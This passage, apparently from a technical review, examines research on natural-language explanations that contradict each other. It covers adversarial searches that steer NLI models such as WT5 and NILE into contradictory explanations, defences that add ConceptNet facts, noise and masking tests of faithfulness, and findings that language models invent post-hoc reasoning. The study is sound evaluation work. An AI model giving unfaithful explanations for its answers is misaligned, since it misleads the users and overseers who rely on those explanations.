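The snowboarding pair illustrates the whole procedure on real outputs. The model's first explanation, "Snowboarding is done outside", fits the entailment pattern "X is Y", and swapping in the contradiction pattern "X is not Y" gives "Snowboarding is not done outside". From that, the reverse model produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside". Given this hypothesis, the original model answered contradiction and gave that same explanation. The new hypothesis is shorter and, if anything, easier than the original, "A guy is outside in the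 snow".

### Do the listed statements really contradict the explanation?

Camburu and colleagues reason that any two labels exclude each other, so moving an explanation from one label's template to another's should automatically create a contradiction. This is true of most of their templates but not all of them, as some statements from the dog example show:

| Statement, with the grammar corrected | Source of the template | Does it contradict "A dog is a type of animal"? |
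|---|---|---|
| Not all dogs are animals | Neutral | Yes |
| A dog is not necessarily an animal | Neutral | Yes |
| A dog is not an animal | Contradiction | Yes |
| A dog is not the same as an animal | Contradiction | No, both are true |
| A dog and an animal are different | Contradiction | Only on some readings |

A given premise and hypothesis can have only one label, but the templates relate two phrases, X and Y, which can be related in several ways at once. In one published pair, the model wrote "Biker and man are different" for one hypothesis and "A biker is a man" for another, both with a premise about a biker in a forest. The first could mean that the biker is not a man, or just that the two words have different meanings, which would not contradict the second.

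The matching seems to have been slightly looser than the exact matching Camburu and colleagues describe. One published pair is "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" and "A man is a prisoner". Swapping templates in the first would give "The man is a prisoner", so the comparison presumably ignored articles.

### How many contradictions the search found

The search began with the explanations for all 9,824 test items. It discarded 2.6% of them, about 255, because they contained no negation and fitted no template. From the rest, it found 1,044 new inputs that led to a contradictory pair of explanations. Different hypotheses often led to the same pair. Removing duplicates left 540 distinct pairs, with an average of 1.93 hypotheses each.

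Camburu and colleagues then checked 100 of the distinct pairs by hand and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82. Most of the unrealistic ones repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training". Applying the 82% to all the distinct pairs gives their final figure:

540 × 0.82 ≈ 443 pairs

443 / 9,824 ≈ 4.51%

With a sample of 100, the 82% estimate has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the number of realistic pairs could be between about 400 and 480, or 4.1% to 4.9% of the size of the test set.

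Camburu and colleagues calculate their 4.51% success rate by dividing the number of contradictory explanation pairs by the number of test items. One item can contribute several pairs, and the same pair found from 30 different items would apparently count only once. The share of items with at least one contradiction could therefore be higher or lower than 4.51%.

The number of pairs is also an uncertain estimate of how many contradictions exist. The search misses any contradiction that its templates don't cover, and it tries only one new hypothesis for each statement. Some recorded pairs may also not be contradictions, because the manual check that produced the 82% assessed the hypotheses but not the explanations. The missed contradictions probably affect the estimate more, since the list in the dog example has 15 patterns and there are many other ways to deny that a dog is an animal.

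The templates also tie this version of the search to e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues suggest replacements for other tasks, such as swapping "green light" and "red light" in a self-driving car's explanations. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general method that doesn't need a reverse model. It extracts simple facts from a question and a language model's explanation, and turns them into yes-or-no follow-up questions, each paired with the answer that would be consistent with the explanation. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers. The model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, then picks the Sikh guest as the one who is "giving". One follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving items.

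The best version of this method produced a fully satisfactory question, with the right expected answer, 45% of the time. Villa and colleagues measured the quality of the questions rather than how often models contradicted themselves, so their results can't be compared with the 4.51%.

### What reading the outputs by hand found

Camburu and colleagues also tried three ways of finding contradictions without the search, and found none. They began by reading the explanations for the first 50 test items. Most of these explanations were about different things, so they were unlikely to conflict.

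Camburu and colleagues next grouped the model's explanations by three words that appeared in contradictions the search had found: "woman", "snowboarding" and "prisoner". The model used "woman" in its explanations for 1,150 test items, and they read a random 20 of these. All 16 explanations with "snowboarding" were consistent with each other. Only one explanation contained "prisoner", so they had nothing to compare it with.

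Finally, they tried inputs that other researchers had designed to confuse models about labels. For the premise "A bird is above water" and the hypothesis "A swan is above water", the model explained that not all birds are swans. When they swapped "bird" and "swan", it explained that a swan is a bird. It also handled "child" and "toddler" correctly.

These checks suggest that contradictions are uncommon on ordinary inputs, as Camburu and colleagues conclude, but the samples are too small to estimate how uncommon. If 5% of the explanations about women contradicted the other 95%, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

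An ordinary user would probably notice a contradictory pair very rarely, because they would have to submit two hypotheses about the same premise, use a wording that triggers the problem, and remember the first explanation when reading the second. Someone who submitted only "The guy is outside" would read that snowboarding is not done outside, and would notice a mistake but not a contradiction. If two people each received one of the explanations, neither could detect the conflict. However, most of the new hypotheses the search found are simple sentences that anyone might type, so a widely used system would probably produce some contradictory pairs in normal use.

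Larger language models sometimes contradict themselves on plainly worded questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and 2025 yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films. They then asked each question with the two things swapped, which reverses the correct answer. They collected 10 responses to each version of 4,834 questions and counted a question as contradictory when a model consistently favoured the same answer to both versions and that answer matched its general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13.49% of questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did it on 0.04%, or two questions.

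These rates measure how often answers conflict. Each answer comes with its own supporting argument, but the arguments don't always contradict each other directly. The rates are still a better guide to ordinary use than the 4.51%, because nobody searched for wordings that would make a particular model fail. However, someone who asks only one version of the question has no sign that anything is wrong.

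### What a contradictory pair proves

If two explanations contradict each other, then at least one is unfaithful or the model's decision process is faulty, or both. If both explanations are faithful, the model relied on a statement for one input and on its opposite for the other. Both can't be true of the same context, so at least one decision relied on something false.

The pair alone doesn't show which fault occurred. In Camburu and colleagues' example of the dog in the image, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether there is an animal and "No" when asked whether there is a Husky. Suppose the image shows a poodle. Both answers are then correct, and at least three different processes could have produced them:

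| What the model did | "There is a dog" | "There is no dog" | Decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the dog for the first question but not for the second | Faithful | Faithful | Faulty for the second question |
| Detected the poodle both times, and answered "No" because a poodle is not a Husky | Faithful | Unfaithful | Sound both times |
| Never detected the dog, and guessed that the image contained an animal | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faulty both times |

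The first row is the case that Camburu and colleagues describe. Nothing in the model's answers or explanations separates it from the other two.

Some researchers infer unfaithfulness from different explanations by adding an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg call it the prediction assumption, which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with the same output. But in all eight pairs that Camburu and colleagues publish, the model's verdict changed as well. Under the prediction assumption, a different verdict implies different reasoning, so a faithful explanation ought to differ too. These pairs therefore give no evidence of unfaithfulness under this assumption, though a pair with different explanations and the same verdict would.

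Researchers also disagree about whether tests of a model's outputs can measure faithfulness at all. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency, because they ignore the model's inner workings. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing part of an input changes the model's output probabilities, the model's reasoning does depend on that part, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this.

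That seems a fair defence of tests that measure what influenced the verdict. It is a weaker defence of the search by Camburu and colleagues, which compares one explanation with another and never measures what either verdict depended on. Villa and colleagues similarly say that their follow-up questions are no substitute for a test of faithfulness.

Arcuschin and colleagues tried to resolve the same ambiguity. A model might produce "no" first and then generate an argument for it, which would make the argument unfaithful. Or the new wording might cause the model to recall different facts, in which case both arguments could be faithful, as in the dog example. In one of their cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, the facts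 stayed the same and it again answered "no", but now its argument was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

In the typical model, 18% of the flagged questions were like this one, and differences in what the model recalled can't explain them. In another 52%, the model changed its facts but not its argument, so differences in recall might explain those. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that before a model starts writing its reasoning, its internal state partly reveals whether it leans towards yes or no. Based on this evidence as well as the contradictions, they conclude that invented arguments are the likelier explanation overall, but they haven't established causation.

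### Why the result does not carry over to joint models

The pipeline's second network bases its verdict only on the explanation that the first network writes. When that explanation is "Snowboarding is not done outside", the second network answers "contradiction", which is wrong because a man snowboarding in midair is outside. The inconsistency between the pipeline's explanations has therefore led to inconsistent verdicts.

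This should happen often, because the search is designed to steer the model towards another label's template, and the second network is very good at inferring the label from an explanation's wording. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that, for this model, their search also implicitly attacks the label. But the new verdict isn't always wrong. For the premise "A hockey player in helmet", the search produced the hypothesis "A man is playing hockey", and the model reasonably answered neutral, since the player might be a woman or might not be playing.

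The verdict doesn't always follow the explanation either. One premise described two women and a man eating and drinking, and the new hypothesis was "Three women are sitting down eating". The first network generated the explanation "Two women and a man are three women", which is absurd but supports entailment. The second network predicted neutral, even though that explanation was its only input.

The pipeline's design also affects which fault is more likely. It uses the explanation to reach the verdict, so a false explanation usually means that the decision went wrong too. The explanation may still be unfaithful to the first network's processing, since that network could have written that snowboarding is not done outside for reasons unrelated to snowboarding.

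A joint model's explanations can contradict each other without any effect on its verdicts. If the model produces verdict and explanation in parallel, it could correctly answer "entailment" to both snowboarding hypotheses while its explanations disagree about whether snowboarding is done outside. A verdict-first model could do the same, because it settles its verdict before writing the explanation. Such a pair of explanations would be stronger evidence of a loose link between verdict and explanation than anything the search found in the pipeline. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, later ran the same search on WT5, a joint model, and also found contradictory pairs.

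## A faster search, and a defence that adds background knowledge

The original search took ten days to run on WT5. It generated 24 million contradictory statements, and WT5 produced 384 of them as explanations. The 24 million statements average more than 2,400 per test item, compared with 15 in the dog example, presumably because many explanations fit the templates in several ways. The templates are also specific to one dataset and miss contradictions that depend on opposites such as "young" and "old".

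Jang and colleagues kept the rest of the procedure, including the reverse model and the exact matching, but replaced the templates with three general rules.

### Three rules for contradicting an explanation

Two of the rules use ConceptNet, a public database that stores everyday facts as triples of two terms and a relation, such as {dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle}. The examples below come from pairs the search found.

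| Rule | First explanation | Contradictory explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a negation | A dirt bike is a motorbike | A dirt bike is not a motorbike |
| Replace an adjective or adverb with its antonym | A person who is good at sports is considered talented | A person who is good at sports is considered untalented |
| Replace the last noun with an unrelated one | A sandy area is made of sand | A sandy area is made of stone |

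Each rule has limits that reduce errors. The search adds a negation only to sentences of the form "A is B" or "A has B" and their plurals, where the result should be grammatical. It replaces one adjective or adverb at a time, because a second change could undo the contradiction. It replaces a noun only at the end of a sentence, because the part-of-speech tagger sometimes mislabelled words in the middle.

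ConceptNet contains errors, such as listing "man" as an antonym of "person" and "flower" as distinct from "plant", so the search would have treated "He is a man" and "He is a person" as a contradiction. Jang and colleagues read 3,000 of the detected contradictions and compiled a short list of triples for the search to ignore. They also discarded pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, because both can be true, as with "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike".

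Some false contradictions remain, such as the published pair "Some dogs implies multiple dogs" and "Some dogs implies not many dogs". Two dogs are multiple dogs but not many, so both statements can be true. Jang and colleagues report how many of the new inputs were natural, but not how many of the final pairs were real contradictions.

### Success rate and hit rate

One test item can lead to several contradictions, so Jang and colleagues use two measures:

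success rate = test items with at least one contradiction / all test items

hit rate = contradictions found / contradictory statements generated

The success rate shows how much of the test set is affected, and the hit rate shows how efficient the search is. The table compares the two searches on WT5-base, which has 220 million parameters.

| | Original search, e-SNLI | New search, e-SNLI | Original search, CoS-E | New search, CoS-E |
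|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 days | 40 minutes | 2.5 days | 5 minutes |
| Statements generated | 24 million | 88,000 | 5 million | 11,000 |
| Contradictions found | 384 | 1,494 | 5 | 13 |
| Hit rate | 0.0016% | 1.70% | 0.0001% | 0.12% |
| Success rate | 2.19% | 12.88% | 0.32% | 0.95% |

On e-SNLI, the new search was 360 times faster and generated about 270 times fewer statements, so most of the speedup came from having fewer to test. It also succeeded on nearly six times as many test items. The model and the test set were the same, so a success rate depends on the search as well as the model, and a low rate may only mean that the search was poor.

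The e-SNLI figures are corrected for unnatural inputs. Jang and colleagues checked 50 of the new hypotheses for each model by hand, judged 84% of WT5's to be natural, and reduced its results accordingly. Without the correction, the success rate for WT5 would be about 15.3%.

The original search's 2.19% on WT5 is not comparable with the 4.51% that Camburu and colleagues reported for their pipeline, because the first figure is based on test items with at least one contradiction and the second on distinct pairs of explanations. Counting every contradiction before removing duplicates gives 384 for WT5 and about 856 for the pipeline (82% of 1,044). These counts are only roughly comparable, because the two runs used different reverse models.

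### Results for joint models and pipelines

Jang and colleagues ran the new search on WT5 and on two pipelines, NILE and CAGE. NILE generates an explanation for each label before choosing a label. CAGE, by Rajani and colleagues, generates an explanation and then passes it to a separate network that answers the question.

In e-SNLI, the search kept the premise and changed the hypothesis, as before. In CoS-E, it kept the question and the correct answer and changed the two wrong answers. One question was what a person who is good at sports is considered. When the choices were "talented", "affluent" and "reproduce", WT5 output "talented". When they were "talented", "untalented" and "good at", it output "untalented" and generated the explanation that people who are good at sports are considered untalented.

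| Model | Type | Dataset | Accuracy | Success rate | Hit rate | Human rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | Pipeline | e-SNLI | 90.7% | 3.13% | 2.27% | 0.80 |
| WT5-base | Joint | e-SNLI | 90.6% | 12.88% | 1.70% | 0.76 |
| CAGE | Pipeline | CoS-E | 61.4% | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.43 |
| WT5-base | Joint | CoS-E | 65.1% | 0.95% | 0.12% | 0.55 |

Three annotators rated whether each of 200 explanations per model justified its answer, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). On CoS-E, WT5 had higher ratings but also more contradictions, and Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations are not necessarily more consistent.

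The conclusion is reasonable, but these results are weak evidence for it. The CoS-E test set has 950 questions, so the success rates correspond to nine questions for WT5 and four for CAGE. On e-SNLI, where the numbers are much larger, the model with better ratings had fewer contradictions.

A stronger reason is that the ratings and the search measure different things. An annotator sees one explanation at a time, for an ordinary input, and can't tell whether the model would contradict it on another input. Bad explanations can also be hard to contradict. For the question about filling something with ink, the CoS-E explanation "health complications" deserves a low rating, but it makes no claim that another explanation could contradict.

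WT5's success rate on e-SNLI is four times NILE's, but some of that gap may reflect how many of each model's explanations fit the rules, rather than joint training making contradictions more common. WT5's hit rate was lower, meaning that a given contradictory statement was less likely to succeed on it than on NILE. The search also seems to have generated far fewer statements for NILE. If NILE had as many contradictions per affected item as WT5, its hit rate implies about 16,000 statements, compared with 88,000 for WT5.

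The models also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of joint training. NILE uses GPT-2 to write its explanations, while WT5 is built on T5, and the two produce their outputs in opposite orders. A fair test would be to train T5 both jointly and as a pipeline on the same data, then run the same search on both and report how many statements it generated for each. Jang and colleagues did not include such a control.

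These rates also don't measure how often a verdict and its explanation disagree. For the hypothesis "The man is riding a motorbike", WT5 predicted contradiction and generated the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. For a hypothesis about people using a plant, it predicted entailment because "A water buffalo is a plant". Both explanations are false, but each supports its verdict. The same is true of the other new WT5 explanations that Jang and colleagues print. These examples are selected, but they suggest that a joint model's explanations can contradict each other across inputs even when each agrees with its own verdict.

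### Adding background facts

Many of the contradictions go against common sense, so Jang and colleagues tried to prevent them by adding facts from ConceptNet to the input. The method identifies entities in the part of the input that stays fixed, such as "dirt bike" and "desert", and finds every triple that contains them. It then scores each triple j:

sⱼ = wⱼ · N / N_rⱼ

Here wⱼ is the triple's weight in ConceptNet, N_rⱼ is the number of retrieved triples with the same relation, and N is a total that is the same for every triple compared. The ranking therefore depends on wⱼ / N_rⱼ, which favours rarer relations. Suppose a search for "dog" returns eight RelatedTo triples and two IsA triples. For a RelatedTo triple with a weight of 2, the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. For an IsA triple with a weight of 1, it is 1/2, or 0.5, so the IsA triple ranks higher despite its lower weight.

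The method keeps the best triple for each entity, turns it into words ("is a" for IsA), and appends it to the input after the word "Context:". For the dirt bike premise, it added that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. WT5 then predicted entailment for both hypotheses, each time with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike.

| Model and dataset | Success rate, before → after | Marked as significant? | Hit rate, before → after | Marked as significant? |
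|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% → 2.42% | Yes | 2.27% → 1.99% | Yes |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 12.88% → 11.45% | No | 1.70% → 1.19% | Yes |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42% → 0.11% | Yes | 0.06% → 0.01% | Yes |
| WT5-base, CoS-E | 0.95% → 0.84% | Yes | 0.12% → 0.09% | Yes |

Accuracy and human ratings rose slightly for every model, so the added facts did no obvious harm, but it is less clear how much they helped. WT5's drop on CoS-E is from nine questions to eight, which would not be significant in any ordinary comparison of two proportions. Jang and colleagues used a t-test but don't explain what it compared.

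WT5's drop on e-SNLI is 1.4 points, or about 140 test items. It is uncertain because the correction for unnatural inputs relies on only 50 hypotheses per model, which adds a standard error of about one point. Without that error, a drop this size would normally be convincing in a test set this large. NILE's drop is somewhat more certain.

Jang and colleagues also report that the added facts defended 58% of the attacked examples, and that 20% of the contradictory examples left afterwards were new. These figures don't fit the attack's success rates. If 42 of every 100 affected examples remained and made up 80% of the new total, that total would be about 53, a fall of nearly half. But on e-SNLI, the attack's success rate fell by only 11% for WT5 and 23% for NILE. If 20% of WT5's remaining contradictory examples on e-SNLI were new, the facts defended about 29% of the original ones, not 58%. The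 published percentages may count something other than test items.

An example counts as defended if the search no longer finds a contradiction. This doesn't prove that the model used the added facts, and some of them are irrelevant. For the dirt bike premise, they included the fact that air has oxygen and a triple about "desert" in the sense of leaving. In another case, NILE had stated that a dog is not a bird and then that a dog is a bird. The added fact was that dogs are distinct from cats, and the second explanation became "A dog looking at water does not imply a bird is near water".

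Jang and colleagues suggest that the model used the fact about cats to infer that dogs differ from other animals. But the search succeeds only if the model produces an exact sentence, so any extra text might prevent a match by changing the wording of its output. They did check whether the search and the defence used the same triples, and found an overlap of 0.3% on e-SNLI and zero on CoS-E. Appending random facts would be a better control. If random facts lowered the success rate as much as the selected facts did, the content of the selected facts would not explain the improvement.

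Added facts can also cause contradictions. In one of the new cases, the pair about sand and stone, WT5 received the fact that sand is related to rock and then explained that a sandy area is made of stone.

### Other defences

Yeh and colleagues use a similar defence for questions about images, but take the facts from GPT-4o instead of ConceptNet. When they changed "Is this at an event?" to "Is this at an invitational?", their model answered no and explained that there were no people in the picture. Given a sentence describing events as organised gatherings, it answered yes and explained that people were dressed up. The results are hard to compare with those for WT5 because Yeh and colleagues measured similarity to human-written explanations instead of counting contradictions.

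A model can also learn consistency from its training examples. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write questions related to a set of existing questions and explanations, and Claude 2 to answer them consistently with the original explanations. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 on these examples. They measured how often the model's answers to follow-up questions matched what a reader would expect from its first explanation, using another language model as the reader. The average rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

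This method rewards consistency with an explanation whether or not the explanation is true. In the paper's illustration, the first explanation is that all birds can fly, so the consistent training example teaches the model that penguins can fly. Average accuracy still rose by two to three points. But when LLaMA-2 wrote its own training examples for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% while accuracy fell by 5.4%.

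Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, aimed instead to make verdicts more robust. They trained pipelines that choose the label from the explanation alone, like the one in which the original search found its contradictions. One attack, which replaces words in the hypothesis with near-synonyms, changed the verdict in 88.5% of attempts against an ordinary classifier and 81.5% against the best pipeline. Koulakos and colleagues did not test whether the pipeline's explanations contradicted each other.

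### Applying the search to fact-checking

No published work appears to have run either search on a fact-checking model or a current large language model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 attacks and classifies them by whether they target the verdict or the retrieval of evidence. It has no category for contradictory explanations. One of the attacks, Fact2Fiction, does exploit a fact-checker's explanations, but uses them to write false evidence that will change its verdicts.

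The closest work on current models keeps the claim fixed. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) runs the same claim and evidence three times and measures how often the verdict stays the same. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) ask a model to explain a claim, first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false. An inference model estimates the probability that the two sets of explanations contradict each other, and the consistency score is one minus the average probability.

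For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a knowledgeable model would name Canberra both times and score highly. A model that simply followed the instructions would argue for Sydney and then against it. The score therefore depends partly on whether a model resists a false assumption. Wang and colleagues sensibly use it to help decide when a fact-checker needs to look for evidence, but it doesn't estimate how often the model contradicts itself in normal use.

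For claim verification, the search would treat the evidence as the context and the claim as the variable part. The following illustration, which is not a reported result, uses the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing.

1. The fact-checker answers "refuted" and gives the reference explanation from e-FEVER, "Janet Leigh was capable of writing".
2. The antonym rule changes this to "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing". The negation rule does nothing, because its patterns include "is" and "has" but not "was". The noun rule might replace "writing" with "reading", which would not create a contradiction.
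3. A reverse model, trained to recover claims from evidence and explanations, receives the same evidence with the altered statement. It writes a new claim, such as "Janet Leigh never wrote a book".
4. The fact-checker judges the new claim against the same evidence. If it explains that "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing", the search has found a contradictory pair.

The search would be much less effective on the explanation E-BART actually gave, that Leigh wrote four books, including two novels. This explanation contains no "is" or "has" and no adjective with an obvious opposite. Replacing "novels" with "memoirs" produces a statement that could also be true, since the other two books could be memoirs. No existing rule changes the number of books, though a new one could. The search might have a low success rate against a fact-checker that gave specific explanations like this, simply because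 the rules rarely applied.

Fact-checking models may also contradict themselves in different ways from models trained on e-SNLI. e-SNLI explanations mostly state common knowledge that the model has to supply, such as that a dog is an animal. A fact-checking model's explanation usually restates the evidence, so the model would have to contradict its input to deny that Leigh wrote books. It seems more likely to contradict itself about whether the evidence covers a point, as E-BART did in the Millers output. A fact-checking version of the search could therefore swap "the evidence states that" with "the evidence does not say whether".

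Long explanations are a bigger problem. Jang and colleagues did not test any because they knew of no suitable dataset. However, Kotonya and Toni had published PUBHEALTH, which contains full articles and journalists' explanations, three years earlier. If a model reproduces each word of a target text with a probability of 0.95, it will reproduce a six-word sentence exactly about 74% of the time, a 30-word explanation 21% of the time, and a 94-word explanation less than 1% of the time. Explanations averaged 94 words when Zarharan and colleagues asked language models for a verdict and an explanation together.

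Changing one sentence of a long explanation also leaves the others in place. If three sentences describe Leigh's books and the fourth now says Leigh could not write, the target text contradicts itself, and a competent model is unlikely to produce it. The search would have to split explanations into single statements and check whether any two conflict. An inference model could compare them, as Camburu and colleagues suggested, but people would need to check the pairs it flagged, since many could be false positives, as with E-BART's judge.

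Villa and colleagues' follow-up questions may suit long explanations better. They need no templates, and explanations with more sentences tended to yield better questions because they contained more statements to ask about. The test used only 20 starting questions.

Testing a claim and its negation would be simpler still. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism, and again when asked whether it is not. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that newer models also have trouble with negation. When a negation ruled out an answer the models had got right, they changed it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. Both findings concern answers rather than explanations.

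FEVER already contains suitable claims, because Thorne and colleagues had annotators write altered versions of claims. Researchers could run a joint model on several claims that share the same evidence and compare its explanations, without training a reverse model or requiring exact matches.

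## Testing whether both outputs depend on the same input

Judge models and searches for contradictions compare texts, so they can't detect whether the verdict and the explanation came from the same processing of the input. The two outputs can agree simply because each is right.

Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model could learn to label inputs and to imitate human explanations without sharing information between the two tasks. In the uniform example, where the hypothesis is that the man is sleeping, the verdict might depend only on the word "sleeping", while the explanation depends on both sentences. Changing the premise to "A man lies in bed with his eyes closed" might then change the explanation but not the verdict.

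Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, note that a model could use the same parameters for two outputs that contradict each other. Finding out whether the same internal process produces both outputs therefore requires changing the input or examining the model's internal calculations.

### Whether both outputs fail at the same noise level

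Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests and ran them on the base version of T5, which they trained jointly on e-SNLI and on both versions of CoS-E. Like WT5, the trained model outputs the verdict before the explanation.

Their first test, robustness equivalence, measures how much noise each output can withstand. T5 represents every input token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. After training, the researchers added random noise to these numbers, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². They then increased σ² and recorded when each output broke down. There are four possible results:

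| | Explanation stable | Explanation unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict stable** | Consistent with a link | Evidence against a strong link |
| **Verdict unstable** | Evidence against a strong link | Consistent with a link |

For verdicts, they measured accuracy and how many labels changed. For explanations, they used a variant of simulatability, which measures how much the explanation improves a separate model's predictions of the correct answer.

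On the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" at every variance up to 15, with a sensible explanation each time. At 20, it produced fragments of the question and the statement that "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets had similar results, and Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the verdict and explanation are strongly associated.

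### Whether both outputs rely on the same words

The second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the input words that matter for the verdict also matter for the explanation. It uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in an input token's embedding would change the model's score for an output token. Summing the absolute values of the gradient's entries gives one importance score for each pair of input and output tokens.

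Let a(xᵢ; ℓₖ) be the importance of input token xᵢ for ℓₖ, the model's score for the k-th output token. Because the verdict and the explanation are parts of one output sequence, the total importance of xᵢ splits in two:

a(xᵢ) = Σ a(xᵢ; ℓₖ) over the verdict's tokens + Σ a(xᵢ; ℓₖ) over the explanation's tokens

The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the input tokens by their importance for one output, such as the verdict.
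2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in every training and test example.
3. Retrain the joint model on the masked examples, since a model trained only on complete sentences might fail on any sentence with gaps.
4. Measure the quality of the other output, in this case the explanation.
5. Compare the result with masking the same number of tokens at random.

Masking the tokens important to the explanation reduced the verdict's accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the tokens important to the verdict. Masking the tokens important to the verdict also damaged explanations more than random masking did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets.

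Random masking is a weak baseline, however, because it often removes words like "a" and "with", while almost any sensible ranking would pick out "hamburger" and "friends". Even two completely separate models would both depend on those words. CoS-E inputs average only about 14 tokens, so masking 10% removes one or two, and there may be few informative words to choose from.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also count a result "notably different from random" in one direction as agreement in that direction, without setting a minimum effect size. Parcalabescu and Frank say that the thresholds in both tests are loosely defined and that some of the design choices lack justification.

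### How unrelated outputs could pass

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The tests may not even be good evidence that the model produces its verdict and explanation through the same process.

Heavy noise on every embedding would make a shared encoder's features useless to both the classifier and the text generator. They would then fail at about the same noise level even if they responded to entirely different words. A later experiment in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) supports this concern. A small Gemma-2 model had to judge whether statements were logical or illogical. Adding Gaussian noise made it assign similar probabilities to both answers, whereas replacing the key words made it switch from one answer to the other. The noise seems to have disrupted the model's ability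 to do the task instead of removing particular information.

The way Wiegreffe and colleagues scored the outputs also makes joint failure more likely, because one formatting error can spoil both measurements. Under heavy noise, the model stops producing the marker that separates the verdict from the explanation. The researchers then can't tell where the verdict ends, so they count it as wrong, and accuracy falls to zero instead of to the level of guessing.

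Even when the marker survives, explanation quality partly depends on the verdict. One CoS-E question asks where a man who wants air conditioning while watching the game will probably install it. With little noise, the model correctly answers "house". With noise of variance 20, it answers "movie theatre" and explains that this "is the only option that is not a movie". The explanation is nonsense, but it supports the new verdict. Even a well-argued explanation for "movie theatre" would lower the quality score, because the score measures how well explanations indicate the correct answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

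Because the model produces its verdict first, the explanation can also depend on the input only through the verdict. For example, a decoder could ignore the question and write a standard argument for whatever verdict it receives. Noise that changes the verdict would then change the explanation, and so would masking the words that led to the verdict. The gradients could show the same pattern, since later words can depend on the decoder's internal states from when it produced the verdict. These tests would detect a real link between the outputs even though the explanation wasn't faithful.

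One simple control would be to test the verdict-only and explanation-only T5 models that Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained, since they report these tests only for the joint model. If the separate models also failed at a noise variance of about 20, the joint model's result would be weak evidence about joint training. A second control would keep the original verdict word in place while adding noise. If the explanation no longer failed, its earlier failure probably came from the change in the verdict.

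A model can also pass the noise test when its outputs disagree. On another question, the joint T5 answers "stress" and explains that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which doesn't obviously support that answer. The answer stays the same and the explanation changes little up to a noise variance of 15, and both break down at 20.

A faithful explanation could also fail the noise test because explanations are longer than verdicts. If noise left each token unchanged 98% of the time, independently, a one-token verdict would remain unchanged 98% of the time, but a 13-token explanation would remain entirely unchanged only 77% of the time.

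### Comparing contributions directly

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, also compares how important each input token is to the verdict and to the explanation, but it needs no retraining and gives a score for each example. It uses Shapley values from game theory. An input token's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of an output token when that input token is added to different subsets of the other input tokens. A 14-token input has 16,384 subsets, so the method samples 29 of them.

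Dividing each value by the total size of all the values makes the two outputs comparable:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

The method averages rⱼ over the tokens of each output, which gives one list of contributions for the verdict and another for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that they have the same proportions. These invented contributions for the "sleeping" example compare one verdict with two possible explanations:

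| Input word | Verdict | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| inspects | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| uniform | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| **CC-SHAP with the verdict** | | **0.97** | **0.33** |

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 language models on 100 examples from each of five tasks. Each model answered a prompt and then explained its answer. The models were not trained jointly on verdicts and explanations for these tasks. The e-SNLI results for ten of the models are below. The "chat" versions have extra training to follow instructions.

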